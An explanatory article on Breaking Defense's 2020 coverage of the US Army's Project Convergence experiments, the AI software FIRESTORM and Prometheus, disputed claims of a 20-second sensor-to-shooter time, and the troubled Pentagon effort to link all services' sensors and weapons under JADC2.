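# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on Project Convergence, JADC2 and the AI-enabled kill chain

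## Who is Sydney Freedberg, and what were Project Convergence and JADC2?

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is a journalist who writes about military technology for Breaking Defense, a trade publication on defense policy and business. In September 2020 the outlet reported on Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments that used artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Project Convergence was the Army's part in Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a larger Pentagon plan to share data among the sensors and weapons of every service. The coverage is an early record, largely in officers' own words, of what the Army thought it was building and why it considered the work urgent.

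### Freedberg and his outlet

Freedberg began covering defense in 1997 at *National Journal*, according to his Breaking Defense author page, *Sydney J. Freedberg Jr*. He has written for Breaking Defense since 2011, when it opened as AOL Defense. Breaking Media bought the site two years later, according to the outlet's profile at Small Wars Journal. Freedberg was deputy editor for the site's first decade and wrote mostly about the US Army. After a long leave, he returned at the start of 2023 as a contributing editor. Breaking Defense described his new role as wide-ranging and said it included cyber capabilities, robotics and AI.

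He still held that post in July 2026, when the Breaking Defense staff page listed him as Contributing Editor, Advanced Technologies, and other reporters covered the Army and military networks. The outlet describes its readers as military, political and industry decision-makers, so many of the people it covers also read it. That probably helps it get interviews with generals, and it lets reporters include technical detail that a newspaper would cut.

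The most important stories here are *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* and *A Slew To A Kill*, which Breaking Defense published in September 2020. Archived copies have no byline. Freedberg very probably wrote them, since the Army was his main subject at the time and two of the three reuse a photograph he took, but it is safer to attribute them to Breaking Defense.

### The kill chain

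A kill chain is the series of steps in attacking a target, from detecting and identifying it to choosing a weapon, firing and checking the result. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a rocket launcher behind a ridge. An analyst has to decide whether the object is a launcher and belongs to the enemy. A headquarters then works out which weapons can reach it, makes sure no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, and gives the job to a howitzer battery some miles back. The battery's crew aims and fires. Afterward, the drone's camera shows whether the launcher is still there.

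The Mitchell Institute (2023), an air-power think tank, counts sensors, the vehicles or aircraft that carry weapons, the weapons, and the networks between them as parts of the kill chain. The networks are a frequent source of delay. The U.S. Army's *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* describes a test in which the Air Force chose a target beyond the range of Army sensors and sent a request for fire to Army artillery. The two services' systems use different message formats, and converting between them can require combining several messages into one. When the conversion works, the request no longer has to go up through layers of organizations in each service.

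Speed is usually measured as sensor-to-shooter time, which covers only part of the chain. It starts when a sensor detects the target, but reports differ on when it ends. Breaking Defense measured it to the moment an artillery unit opens fire, whereas C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) measured it only to the order to engage. Neither version includes the shell's flight or the check afterwards, so an attack with a very short sensor-to-shooter time can still miss or hit the wrong target.

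### Project Convergence and JADC2

The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) defines JADC2 as the Defense Department's plan to connect the sensors and weapon systems of all the military services, and of special operations forces, in a single network. It adds that such a network could "theoretically" respond faster to a strong opponent. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to include allies. Each service contributes its own effort, and the Air Force's is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS).

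Project Convergence is a series of Army experiments. General John "Mike" Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which develops the service's new weapons, presented it on 10 September 2020 in a webcast by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Army's announcement, *Campaign of learning* (Reinier, 2020), described experiments as often as every two weeks, leading up to one large event a year at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert. The first annual event ran from 11 August to 18 September 2020, and demonstrations for senior visitors followed on 21 and 23 September.

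Futures Command was developing 34 high-priority systems, including long-range artillery, aircraft, armored vehicles and radios, that would all have to work together in a war. Murray wanted to use Project Convergence to find out early whether they could. Almost nothing at Yuma was an established program. Murray said his people were piecing together "very immature technologies," with programmers rewriting software every night to fix that day's problems. One of the pieces was FIRESTORM, experimental software that combines sensor data, ranks targets and recommends a weapon for each.

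The first year mostly involved the Army. The main outside contribution General Murray mentioned was targeting data from low-orbit satellites that the Army did not own. Murray and Hagner, an officer on his staff, add in their article *Project Convergence* (2021) that the Marine Corps brought an F-35B fighter, which at first could not communicate with the troops on the ground. By the end of the exercise, it could pass targets to ground weapons and attack targets that ground observers found. The other services were to join in 2021, and Britain and Australia in 2022.

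Project Convergence was therefore a test of the JADC2 plan. Success at Yuma would show that particular systems could exchange data on a friendly range, but most of the work of JADC2 would remain. The experiments did change the Army's goal. Murray and Hagner write that they arrived wanting to connect "any sensor, any shooter, and any C2 node" (C2 is command and control) and left wanting all the sensors but only the best shooter and the right command post. Murray had already told his webcast audience that his view of JADC2 was narrower than the slogans suggested. He said that an enemy would jam and hack the links and that there would not be enough bandwidth to send everything everywhere.

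The Army is still working on the same problem under another name, Next Generation Command and Control. In June 2026 it chose the defense company Anduril to lead work on the system's shared data layer, Pomerleau (2026) reported for Breaking Defense in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. Anduril had spent the previous year testing a full prototype with the 4th Infantry Division.

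### Why the Army wanted speed

Against an opponent like Iraq, Murray said, "it was probably okay to take tens of minutes" between identifying a target and hitting it, but it would not be against Russia or China. Murray and Hagner said the Army's traditional call for fire, the request an observer sends to the artillery, took 10 to 20 minutes.

The reason for the comparison is that Russia and China have their own sensors and long-range weapons, so the two sides are racing. In Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster*, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the experiments at Yuma, said the Army would fire first and leave the enemy reacting. Lieutenant General Jim Richardson, Murray's deputy, extended the argument to command in general. He said in the Army's announcement that decisions that used to take days would have to take minutes.

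The argument is reasonable but imprecise, because nobody in these accounts says how long a Russian or Chinese unit needs to complete its own kill chain, or how fast would be fast enough. Without such a figure, one can agree that 20 minutes is too slow and still not know whether 20 seconds has any advantage over two minutes. A kill chain also needs more than speed. The Mitchell Institute, writing about the Air Force, lists scale, scope and survivability as well, and warns that China's military has developed countermeasures against every step of American kill chains. If jamming cuts the link between the drone and the battery, the speed of the software at either end hardly matters. Murray made a similar point in his own warning about contested networks.

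### Future Combat Systems

Two of the three Yuma stories compare Project Convergence with Future Combat Systems (FCS), the Army's previous attempt at a networked force. *Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), Government Accountability Office testimony to the Senate, describes FCS as a family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and systems linked by an advanced information network. The Army hired Boeing to help define and develop FCS. The program was meant to give commanders a view of the entire battlefield, and its slogan, which Breaking Defense called awkward, was "see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively."

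Accounts differ on why FCS failed. *A Slew To A Kill* mentions only, in a brief aside, that FCS could never get its network to work. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who ended the program in 2009, gave other reasons. According to Robinson (2009), in *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS*, Gates objected that the program, and above all its crewed vehicles, did not reflect the lessons of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to its ballooning cost and to a contract that tied the company's fees only loosely to performance. The aside may single out the network because that is the part of the story that bears on Yuma.

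Murray and Hagner think the mistake came earlier, in how the Army wrote its requirements. They quote a study by the research organization RAND that found the Army had set out to design a whole brigade around technologies that were "largely underdeveloped, untested, and unknown". Planners assumed that these would mature on schedule. In a later series of trials, the Network Integration Evaluations, the Army used mature equipment but fixed the requirements for each item before anyone had tested whether the items worked together. Under Project Convergence, the Army was supposed to experiment first and write requirements afterwards.

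The network is also structured differently. Doug Bush, who followed FCS as a congressional staff member and later became the Army's head of acquisition, told The National Interest in *This Failed Combat Program Is Still Transforming the U.S. Army* that the old idea of the network was still valid, but that the network was now "a collection of many, many programs" rather than part of one big one. A single failure can no longer end the whole effort, but somebody has to make all those programs work together, which was the job at Yuma.

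Breaking Defense's own verdict on the comparison was favorable. *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* says technology "may finally be catching up to the vision." *A Slew To A Kill* says without that hedge that eleven years of progress "have made a dramatic difference," and credits the progress to Silicon Valley rather than the military. Both stories take their evidence from what the generals said about the experiments they were running.

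### How the reporting works, and what it can establish

The Yuma coverage relies mainly on a long interview with the officer in charge, Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who led the Army's work on new aircraft. He told Breaking Defense that drone tires were exploding on the hot ramp and that some of his people were working 20 hours a day to make systems exchange data they were never designed to share. He said the link between air and ground had taken most of the work, "because that's hard." None of this is in the Army's announcement. Officers often volunteer such details when they talk to a reporter who knows the equipment.

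Freedberg also suggested to Coffman that the AI might fire the weapons as well as aim them. The general answered, "That is nowhere on the scope," and pledged to keep a human in the loop, meaning that no weapon would fire until a person approved. His answer proves nothing about future weapons, but it puts a named official on record, and later policy can be compared with what he said.

The writer adds history and his own judgments around the quotations. He notes that the Army first explored the idea of a shared digital map, like the one at Yuma, in its Advanced Warfighting Experiments of the late 1990s. Freedberg does the same in his signed work, where he is sometimes much harsher. In a Breaking Defense story about a new helicopter engine, he wrote of the Army "having wasted tens of billions and almost 30 years" since the Cold War.

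Freedberg labels his guesses as guesses. Murray had told the webcast that "a developmental program" at a base in Washington State processed the targeting data, and Freedberg called this "almost certainly some form of artificial intelligence." He also mentioned an Army targeting battalion at the same base, but noted that Murray had not said whether it was involved. The guess about AI turned out to be right. *A Slew To A Kill* describes an AI hub at that base, distinct from FIRESTORM.

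All three stories carry a Washington dateline, although Freedberg has also filed from elsewhere, including the Huntsville, Alabama, stories collected in Breaking Defense's *space & missile defense 2015*. The Yuma stories rest on a webcast and two interviews, and all three generals were describing projects they ran. Such reporting is good evidence of what the Army claimed and when, how the designers meant the parts to fit together, and which faults they were willing to admit. It cannot show how often the chain worked, who timed it, or whether the software identified its targets correctly. Murray's claim of "some success" at under 20 seconds, for example, did not include the number of attempts.

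Reporters who went to the visitor days could add some of the missing details. Ashley Roque, who later joined Breaking Defense, attended for the military publisher Janes. Roque's *Lessons learned* reported several misfires and growing tension in the command post over whether the network was to blame. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* noted that the video feed showed a weapon firing and the target still standing. Being there helped less with the timing. Roque found the events hard to follow at that speed and wrote only that the Army had "seemingly" met its goal. A year later, the Congressional Research Service (2021) still qualified the 20-second figure with "supposedly".

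## How did the Army get from detecting a target to firing in 20 seconds?

The Army cut the time mainly by having machines pass data directly to one another. Previously, operators had to decide by phone which weapon would fire at which target, according to C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence*. Murray had also expected people at Yuma to copy information by hand between systems, but his teams automated that too, he said in C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). The 20-second figure applies only to the faster runs, and the clock stopped before the shell landed.

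### One target, from orbit to cannon

The most complete public account of a single shot comes from the demonstration of 23 September 2020, which simulated a land invasion in 2035. Low-orbit satellites took images of the range and sent them to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, 1,300 miles from Yuma. The station stood in for the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), which the Army was still developing. There, an AI program called Prometheus combined the sensor data and identified targets. According to Government Executive's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020), the satellites had found anti-aircraft missile launchers, and an operator at the station then sent the target data to Yuma.

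The Army had to improvise to get the data to Arizona. It wanted to use communications satellites in low orbit, but too few had been launched. Major General Peter Gallagher, who ran the Army's network modernization, said in Breaking Defense's *'Improvised Mode'* (2020) that most of the traffic went through satellites in much higher, geosynchronous orbits. A specialized signal battalion supplied the ground equipment, which most Army units did not have.

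At Yuma the target appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit, software that maps friendly and enemy forces. Troops could also see this shared map, called the common operational picture, on handheld devices. FIRESTORM compared the available weapons and recommended the Extended Range Cannon, a prototype howitzer with a range of about 70 kilometers. Operators approved the choice with a few clicks, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away. C4ISRNET reported that the steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

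An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found. C4ISRNET does not say whether any of the 20-second runs included that check, which would presumably have taken much longer unless a drone was already overhead.

Drones and ground robots could also start the process. Some Gray Eagle drones carried Dead Center, software that recognizes objects on board, so the drone did not have to send raw data to a command post. On 23 September, Dead Center located an armored vehicle standing in for an enemy air-defense command post, and a Gray Eagle flying autonomously at 300 feet then hit it with a Hellfire missile, Government Executive reported. In another test, according to Asia Times, a ground robot recognized a T-72 tank beyond the range of the robot's own weapons. The robot uploaded the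 target's data to the network and, after a person approved, called in artillery. Coffman told Freedberg that the robot's computer vision was "nascent, but it is working."

### How FIRESTORM chose a weapon

FIRESTORM stands for FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations. Government engineers in New Jersey had been working on it for a couple of years, and Coffman first heard of it in July 2019. The software updates the shared map and also picks a weapon for each target, based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats.

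FIRESTORM also coordinates fire between units. Suppose two rocket launchers appear at once, and a howitzer and an armed drone can each reach both. On their own, the two crews might fire at the same launcher and leave the other alone. FIRESTORM assigns each target to one weapon. It also avoids weapons whose fire would interfere with aircraft, as officials explained in AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*.

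Public accounts do not describe the algorithm in detail. In AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology*, program manager Ketula Patel described a "decision tree" with many factors. The 2020 version had only one "decision node," and the Army planned for the 2021 version to weigh more factors. The problem at Yuma was also small. According to *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020), the Army planned the September demonstrations around two sensors, two weapons and two targets at a time. The number of ways to give each weapon its own target rises from two with two weapons and two targets to more than 3.6 million with ten of each. A computer can handle that quickly, but good recommendations with two weapons and two targets are weak evidence of how good they would be with ten of each.

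Yuma sped up FIRESTORM's development. Murray and Hagner write that the system went from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's technology readiness scale, roughly from a laboratory proof of concept to a prototype tested in realistic conditions.

### Slew to cue

FIRESTORM could also help aim a vehicle's gun. Many Army trucks have a remote weapon station, a roof-mounted gun that a soldier inside aims with a screen and joystick. Because the gun's controls are electronic, software can turn it too. In "slew to cue," FIRESTORM sends the target's location (the cue) and the mount turns (slews) until the gun points at it. The soldier then looks through the sights and decides whether to fire, Coffman told Breaking Defense.

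Slew to cue mostly saves the time spent searching. A gunner who hears on the radio that an enemy vehicle is somewhere to the northeast has to find it before aiming. With slew to cue, the gun and its sights already point to the right place if the coordinates are correct. At Yuma, ordinary armored trucks stood in for vehicles that the Army was still developing, some robotic and others able to operate with or without a crew.

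FIRESTORM sent targeting data for artillery crews to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), their existing fire-control software. A gunner in a truck may notice that the supposed enemy vehicle is a tractor, but a howitzer crew 40 kilometers away can't see its target. Misidentifications therefore have to be caught earlier, and Coffman said that a person had to confirm each target first.

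In 2021, Patel described a more limited role for FIRESTORM. She told AFCEA that it would warn a tank commander of dangers out of sight and send other units a request for help if there were too many targets. It would not intervene when the commander was fighting a target already in view.

### Two AI hubs and a "federation"

In its first report, on 10 September, Breaking Defense said the command hub at Lewis-McChord chose the weapon. Coffman later explained the division of labor to the outlet more clearly. FIRESTORM, at Yuma, linked sensors to weapons for divisions and smaller units. The hub at Lewis-McChord played the part of a theater headquarters, which directs a war across a whole region. The hub tested whether the Army could coordinate fire on that scale, as its planned long-range missiles would require. The two systems used some of the same data, and both contributed to the shared map.

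Breaking Defense called this a federation of "more specialized, less ambitious AIs" and contrasted it with Skynet, the computer that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The description fits the demonstration well, since each program did a limited job and none could have run the battle alone. Prometheus found targets in satellite data, Dead Center found them from a drone, and FIRESTORM matched them to weapons. Using separate programs also let the Army try out alternatives. It put the Maven Smart System, from the Pentagon's Project Maven, on the same Gray Eagle as Dead Center. An officer told C4ISRNET that the two overlapped and that carrying both helped the Army compare them.

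According to the same Breaking Defense story, a single central AI would be rigid and vulnerable. A federation of AIs solves only part of that problem. If Dead Center fails, FIRESTORM can still use targets from other sensors. But the satellite shot needed the ground station, Prometheus, FIRESTORM and the links between them to work in sequence, so a failure in any of them would have stopped it.

### Where the 20 seconds came from

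The 20-second figure first appeared in two accounts of Murray's webcast of 10 September 2020. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that the Army already had "some success" at getting from satellite detection to shots fired in under 20 seconds. Lacdan, writing for the Army's news service the next day, reported that teams would attempt this on 21 and 23 September, and that a demonstration had to take less than 20 seconds to succeed. Both accounts can be true if a few early runs had beaten 20 seconds and the Army hoped to repeat them in front of visitors. In that case, the 20 seconds usually given as the demonstrations' result was originally their goal.

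Lacdan described the 20 seconds as ending when the target was hit. That is impossible for the 40-kilometer shot, because the shell would have had to average two kilometers a second, about twice the speed at which shells leave a long-range howitzer. C4ISRNET's definition, which stops at the order to engage, is more plausible. Under that definition, the time depended on the quality of the network and how many hops the data made.

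The 32-second figure comes from a U.S. Army article that seems to date from about 10 September. According to the article, earlier technology took almost 20 minutes to return data to soldiers, and FIRESTORM could do it in 32 seconds. A chain that included FIRESTORM could not finish in 20 seconds if FIRESTORM alone needed 32, so the two figures must describe different runs, software versions or stages. A year later, Murray and Hagner put FIRESTORM's time at under 30 seconds.

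The old time varies too, and 20 minutes is the slow end of Murray and Hagner's range for a traditional call for fire. Fox News reported a drop from "as much as 20 minutes" to "as little as 20-seconds in some cases," a 60-fold speedup that compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one. Going from ten minutes to 30 seconds would be a 20-fold speedup. Lieutenant General Richardson gave a better baseline after the 2021 experiments, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies event *Project Convergence: An Experiment for Multidomain Operations*. He said units at the National Training Center took 14 minutes on average from seeing a target to putting rounds on it, but he gave the new time only as "seconds."

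| Date of report | Source | Old time | New time | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2020 | Murray, in Breaking Defense | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds, with "some success" | Detection to artillery firing |
| About 10 September 2020 | U.S. Army | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Return of data to soldiers |
| 11 September 2020 | Lacdan | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds, as a goal | Seeing the target to hitting it |
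| September 2020 | Government Executive | 15 minutes | Under one minute | Sensing the target to hitting it |
| 25 September 2020 | C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Data collection to order to engage |
| October 2021 | Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | Call-for-fire mission |
| After the 2021 event | Richardson | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" | Seeing the target to rounds on target |

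Coffman was more careful than most. In *A Slew To A Kill*, which Breaking Defense published before the 23 September demonstration, he said his team was still collecting data "to get an exact number" and would say only that the time had fallen from tens of minutes to seconds. That claim seems well supported. On good runs, the electronic part of the process probably took 20 to 30 seconds.

A later claim suggests that 20-second runs were not yet normal in 2020. Alex Miller, an Army science adviser, said in Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) that data now reached weapons crews two orders of magnitude faster than at the first Project Convergence. He was describing processes that had gone from minutes to seconds, whereas a hundredfold improvement on 20 seconds would be a fifth of a second. He also gave part of the credit to simpler procedures.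 Either he was timing something else, or much of the work in 2020 had still taken minutes.

### The conditions at Yuma

Gallagher told Breaking Defense that much of the equipment had probably never been connected to anything outside a laboratory before June 2020. The Army had designed many of the radios to link ground troops within one infantry brigade but was now using them to carry targeting data from satellites and experimental drones. Laboratory staff would change a setting to fix their own system and unknowingly cause trouble across the whole network.

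This is why programmers had to rewrite code every night. They could change FIRESTORM on the spot because the government owned it and did not need a company's permission, Coffman told The Washington Times (2020). Besides the burst drone tires, the desert brought crosswinds that grounded aircraft on many days, Murray said.

The tests were also easier than a war in other ways. The engineers who had built the systems were there to repair them. Murray told reporters that the Army had started six weeks earlier with much more technology than it showed on 23 September, and had deliberately worked out what would be ready. The enemy was also fairly passive. Thomas Spoehr, a retired lieutenant general then at the Heritage Foundation, noted in *Project Convergence: Its Success Could Draw Army Astray* (2020) that the Army planned to add a live opposing force and jamming the following year. He praised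 the Army for accepting failures but warned that as such events grow and attract attention, organizers are tempted to fix the results in advance to avoid embarrassment.

### The misses of 23 September

In 2020, the Army flew reporters to Yuma, where they watched the embarrassing misfires that Roque described. C4ISRNET reported two misses and their causes.

In the first failure, one Gray Eagle found a target and ordered another to drop a glide bomb. The first drone was supposed to guide the bomb over the network, but the connection failed and the bomb missed. In the second, a shell from the new cannon landed accurately but did not explode. Brigadier General John Rafferty, who oversaw the Army's long-range weapons, was disappointed to find "a hole in the ground right next to the target." There may have been more failures. Government Executive said that video showed targets still standing "in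 several instances," while Murray admitted missing "a couple."

The network, which people in the command post were already blaming, caused the glide bomb's miss. The other miss, a dud shell, had nothing to do with data or AI. Coffman argued that the experiment was about everything that happens before someone pulls the trigger, and by that standard the shell hardly counts against it. The glide bomb's miss is harder to excuse because the bomb needed the network after its release. Judged only by sensor-to-shooter time, that attack would have counted as a success.

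Coffman conceded at a press conference that day that the network was "not going to be sufficient to scale," as AFCEA reported, though Murray denied it was the weak link. Coffman also called the target-recognition software "brittle," even though the Army had prepared more than 3.5 million images of tanks and other vehicles for training.

### What the Army has not published

The Army does not appear to have published how many times it ran the full chain in 2020, how often the chain failed, or how often the software identified a target correctly. Officials said they had used satellite data more than 350 times in six weeks, but not how many of those uses led to a shot. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy came closest to giving a number of trials when he told reporters that they might have seen "the fourth rep" and should come back when there had been 400. He was making a point about practice, so four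 isn't a reliable count.

Some of this information probably exists. The Army's test and evaluation command took part at Yuma, and Coffman said his team was recording times. But Patel told AFCEA in 2021 that "we don't have quantified data" on the quality of FIRESTORM's recommendations. Her team planned to run simulations in fiscal year 2022 to measure it.

The Army collected far more data at the 2021 event, where it had over 300 analysts and data collectors. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that soldiers had rewritten recognition software in the field after it misclassified targets. He did not say how often that happened, and he declined to say how many combinations of sensors and weapons the Army had tested.

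## Why has it been hard to link every service's sensors and weapons?

The Army spent weeks at Yuma making a small set of systems, most of them its own, work together. To connect all the services, the Pentagon also had to decide whose design to follow. The Army and the Air Force were arguing about that before the first Project Convergence began.

In early 2020, the Air Force was promoting ABMS as the basis for command and control in every service. Army generals objected at a classified conference at Nellis Air Force Base. Lieutenant General Eric Wesley, head of the Army's Futures and Concepts Center, gave an unclassified account of the meeting in Breaking Defense's *ABMS Can't Be 'Sole Solution' For Joint C2, Army Tells Air Force*. He said ABMS "cannot be the sole solution" because it did not allow for the Army's scale or the other services' particular needs. Like the Yuma stories, the article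 is unsigned but very probably by Freedberg, whose photographs it uses.

### The Air Force's shared cloud

ABMS began as a replacement for JSTARS, a fleet of aging Boeing 707s with powerful surveillance radars. The Air Force planned to do the same job with sensors on satellites, drones and crewed aircraft, and later widened the plan to include the other services. Freedberg covered the wider plan in Breaking Defense's *Air Force ABMS* (2019). Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, said all the services would share a digital map of ships, vehicles and aircraft, where users could click any icon to see what it was and where it was going. The Air Force already had a cloud-based system for tracking aircraft and targets. Dunlap hoped to test sending its data to ground troops that December.

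A cloud is a set of remote computers that users reach over a network. It lets a ship, a fighter and an artillery battery all put data in one place, in agreed formats, and take out what they need. Without one, engineers have to build links between particular systems, or staff officers have to retype data from one system into another, though Freedberg reported that some passed sticky notes instead.

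The Air Force could not order the other services to join, so Dunlap planned a round of talks and a field experiment every four months, and Brigadier General David Kumashiro counted on "the fear of missing out." CSIS's *Making the Most of the Air Force's Investment* called the approach "if you build it, they will come." Congress was another obstacle. Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, admitted in Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Defines Radical Vision For Command And Control* that aircraft and ships are easier to sell in Washington because people can count them.

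Freedberg thought ABMS could become indispensable if it worked, but he called the vision "extremely ambitious" and "still quite vague." He also quoted the House Armed Services Committee, which was worried that the program had no clear benchmarks for measuring progress.

### The Army's thousands of soldiers

Wesley said that other services might have hundreds of things to connect where the Army had thousands. A single combat brigade has more than 4,200 soldiers, and each of them can both spot a target and shoot at one. Commanders want to know where every soldier is, because one in the wrong place may die from friendly fire. (The Air Force owns more than 5,400 aircraft and satellites, so Wesley's contrast only makes sense for the forces in a particular operation.)

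Breaking Defense argued that adding ten times as much equipment isn't enough to let a network built for hundreds of users handle thousands. Each node, which may be an aircraft, a soldier or a headquarters, can pair with every other node. Since each pair involves two nodes, *n* nodes can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 400 nodes to 4,200, or 10.5 times as many, raises the number of possible pairs from 79,800 to 8,817,900, or about 110 times as many.

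The story says that potential connections grow "exponentially," but they grow quadratically, so doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the connections. Exponential growth would soon be far worse, because connections would double every time the network gained a fixed number of nodes.

A real network need not connect every pair of soldiers, since a rifleman has no reason to exchange data with most of the brigade. If each soldier's radio reported only to one central server, 4,200 soldiers would need 4,200 links. The calculation rules out connecting everyone directly to everyone else, but ABMS might still have been able to serve the Army. The server would still have to handle all the traffic, and anyone who lost the link to it would lose the shared map.

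The better argument against relying on the cloud was that soldiers can lose their connection to it. Aircraft mostly communicate through open air, whereas hills, trees and concrete buildings block soldiers' signals. Major General David Bassett, who ran the Army's purchases of battlefield networks, said the Air Force's concept was "heavily cloud-reliant." The Army wanted to add many small servers near the front, in vehicles, robots and even backpacks. A squad in a tunnel could then keep sharing data among its members after losing its satellite link. But each small server holds only part of the data, and some of that may be out of date.

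The Army and the Air Force disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. Bassett accepted that some data belonged in a joint cloud and that all the services might come to share parts of ABMS. Dunlap wanted components that would "snap together like Lego blocks." By October 2020 the two services had agreed to work together more closely for two years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### Sharing data without sharing control

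In a later interview, Breaking Defense's *Don't Rush To JADC2*, General Murray proposed that the Air Force continue with ABMS, the Army build a network for ground forces, and the Joint Staff "build us the highway," meaning common rules that every service's systems had to follow. He wanted to avoid both another Future Combat Systems, which had cost some $20 billion, and separate networks that would need some "translation box" between them.

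The Army's missile-defense network, IBCS, shows why the services were wary of connecting everything. It can combine data from several radars into one track of an incoming missile, and experiments had already fed it data from an Air Force F-35 and a Marine Corps radar. But as Breaking Defense's *Army IBCS* explains, more users and data generally slow a network, and a delay of a fraction of a second can make an interceptor miss. Major General Robert Rasch said the Army would therefore decide case by case which outside sensors to add.

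IBCS can also tell Army radars where to look. Rasch doubted that another service would let it "basically take over my radar," since each service had bought its radars for its own missions. That reluctance has little to do with technology, and an Air Force commander may be happy to send the Army a radar track but refuse to let Army software point the radar somewhere else.

### Rainmaker and the missing details about a tank

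Even when two systems can exchange messages, the messages may leave out what the receiver needs. Breaking Defense's *Project Rainmaker*, another unsigned first-person story, reported in November 2020 on the Army's attempt to fix this. Many military systems used compact message formats from the 1990s, which suited slow radio links. Upesh Patel, an engineer at the Army laboratory that developed Rainmaker, said a targeting message could easily contain "a tank" but could not easily add that the tank had extra armor, or active protection, which intercepts incoming missiles.

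Details such as a target's defenses affect the choice of weapon. A missile that would destroy an ordinary tank may fail against one with active protection, so a commander might fire several or use something else. Software such as FIRESTORM can't allow for defenses left out of the message about the target.

Rainmaker was a data fabric, a set of common standards and software interfaces that let incompatible systems exchange data. It was supposed to pass the full record from machine to machine so nobody had to retype it. It would also check permissions for each piece of data, so an ally without clearance for one line of a report would still receive the rest. Older systems often withheld the whole file.

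Frontline units lack the bandwidth for fuller records, and the laboratory concentrated on that part of the problem. During the 2020 experiments, Rainmaker sent detailed targeting data from a simulated brigade command post in Washington State to a battalion command post at Yuma. Major General Gallagher stressed that other systems, not Rainmaker, directed the live weapons. The successful shots at Yuma are therefore not evidence that Rainmaker worked.

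Gallagher called the slogan of linking every sensor to any shooter "aspirational" and said such links would never happen without a data fabric. The Army gave Palantir and General Dynamics about $2 million each to build prototypes and hoped to give combat brigades a first version in 2023. Heininger (2021) reported in *Bridging the gap* that the Army used a data fabric at the next Project Convergence.

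### A "minimum viable" version

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took up the problem of linking the services in January 2023 by relaunching the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which brought together people from every service and several of the commands that run military operations around the world (Dietlin, 2023, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*). The office ran the experiments about every three months, using live data on working networks. Some dealt with finding and attacking targets across services, and others with sharing data between commands or with allies.

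On 21 February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now." She credited the experiments and called the result fast and extremely reliable. Citing security, she would not say where the capability was or what it was for (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Outsiders therefore could not check the claim or tell how much of the original plan it covered.

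The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported some gains in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). U.S. Central Command said that tools from one experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. Another experiment joined planning software to logistics data, so planners could see at once whether they could supply a proposed course of action. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which ran its own experiments, had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and believed that better AI might raise this to 5,000. These accounts suggest that parts of the plan worked, although the tenfold figure comes from the command that uses the tools and the 5,000 figure is a hope.

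### What the auditors found in 2025

GAO was much more critical of the plan as a whole. Six years after starting CJADC2, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, although it had requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort for fiscal year 2025 alone. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. Operations centers still relied largely on analysts reading data on several systems and typing it into another, a practice GAO calls the "swivel chair."

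This confirms the House committee's 2019 complaint about benchmarks, and it applies to the entire effort, not only to ABMS. Freedberg's word "vague" also remained accurate. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) found "some confusion" about what ABMS was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On ABMS, Air Force Steers Between Status Quo and 'Boiling the Ocean'* reported that the program's definition was still a work in progress five years after the Air Force began to rethink the program.

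Wesley was right that ABMS would not become the sole solution. His prediction was partly self-fulfilling because the Army had refused to adopt ABMS, so nobody found out whether it could have grown to the Army's size. Murray's plan, the Army's alternative, depended on the Joint Staff's "highway," but GAO judged that the strategies and reference designs the Pentagon produced did not do that job. The services went on building largely in isolation. Todd Harrison, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had predicted "multiple stove-piped networks" unless the Pentagon set up a joint program office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of JADC2 Coordination Across Services is 'Recipe for Disaster,' Analyst Warns*.

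The Pentagon avoided the giant program that Murray feared. CJADC2 is officially a concept and lacks the cost, schedule and performance targets of a weapons program, so it is hard to tell whether it is succeeding.

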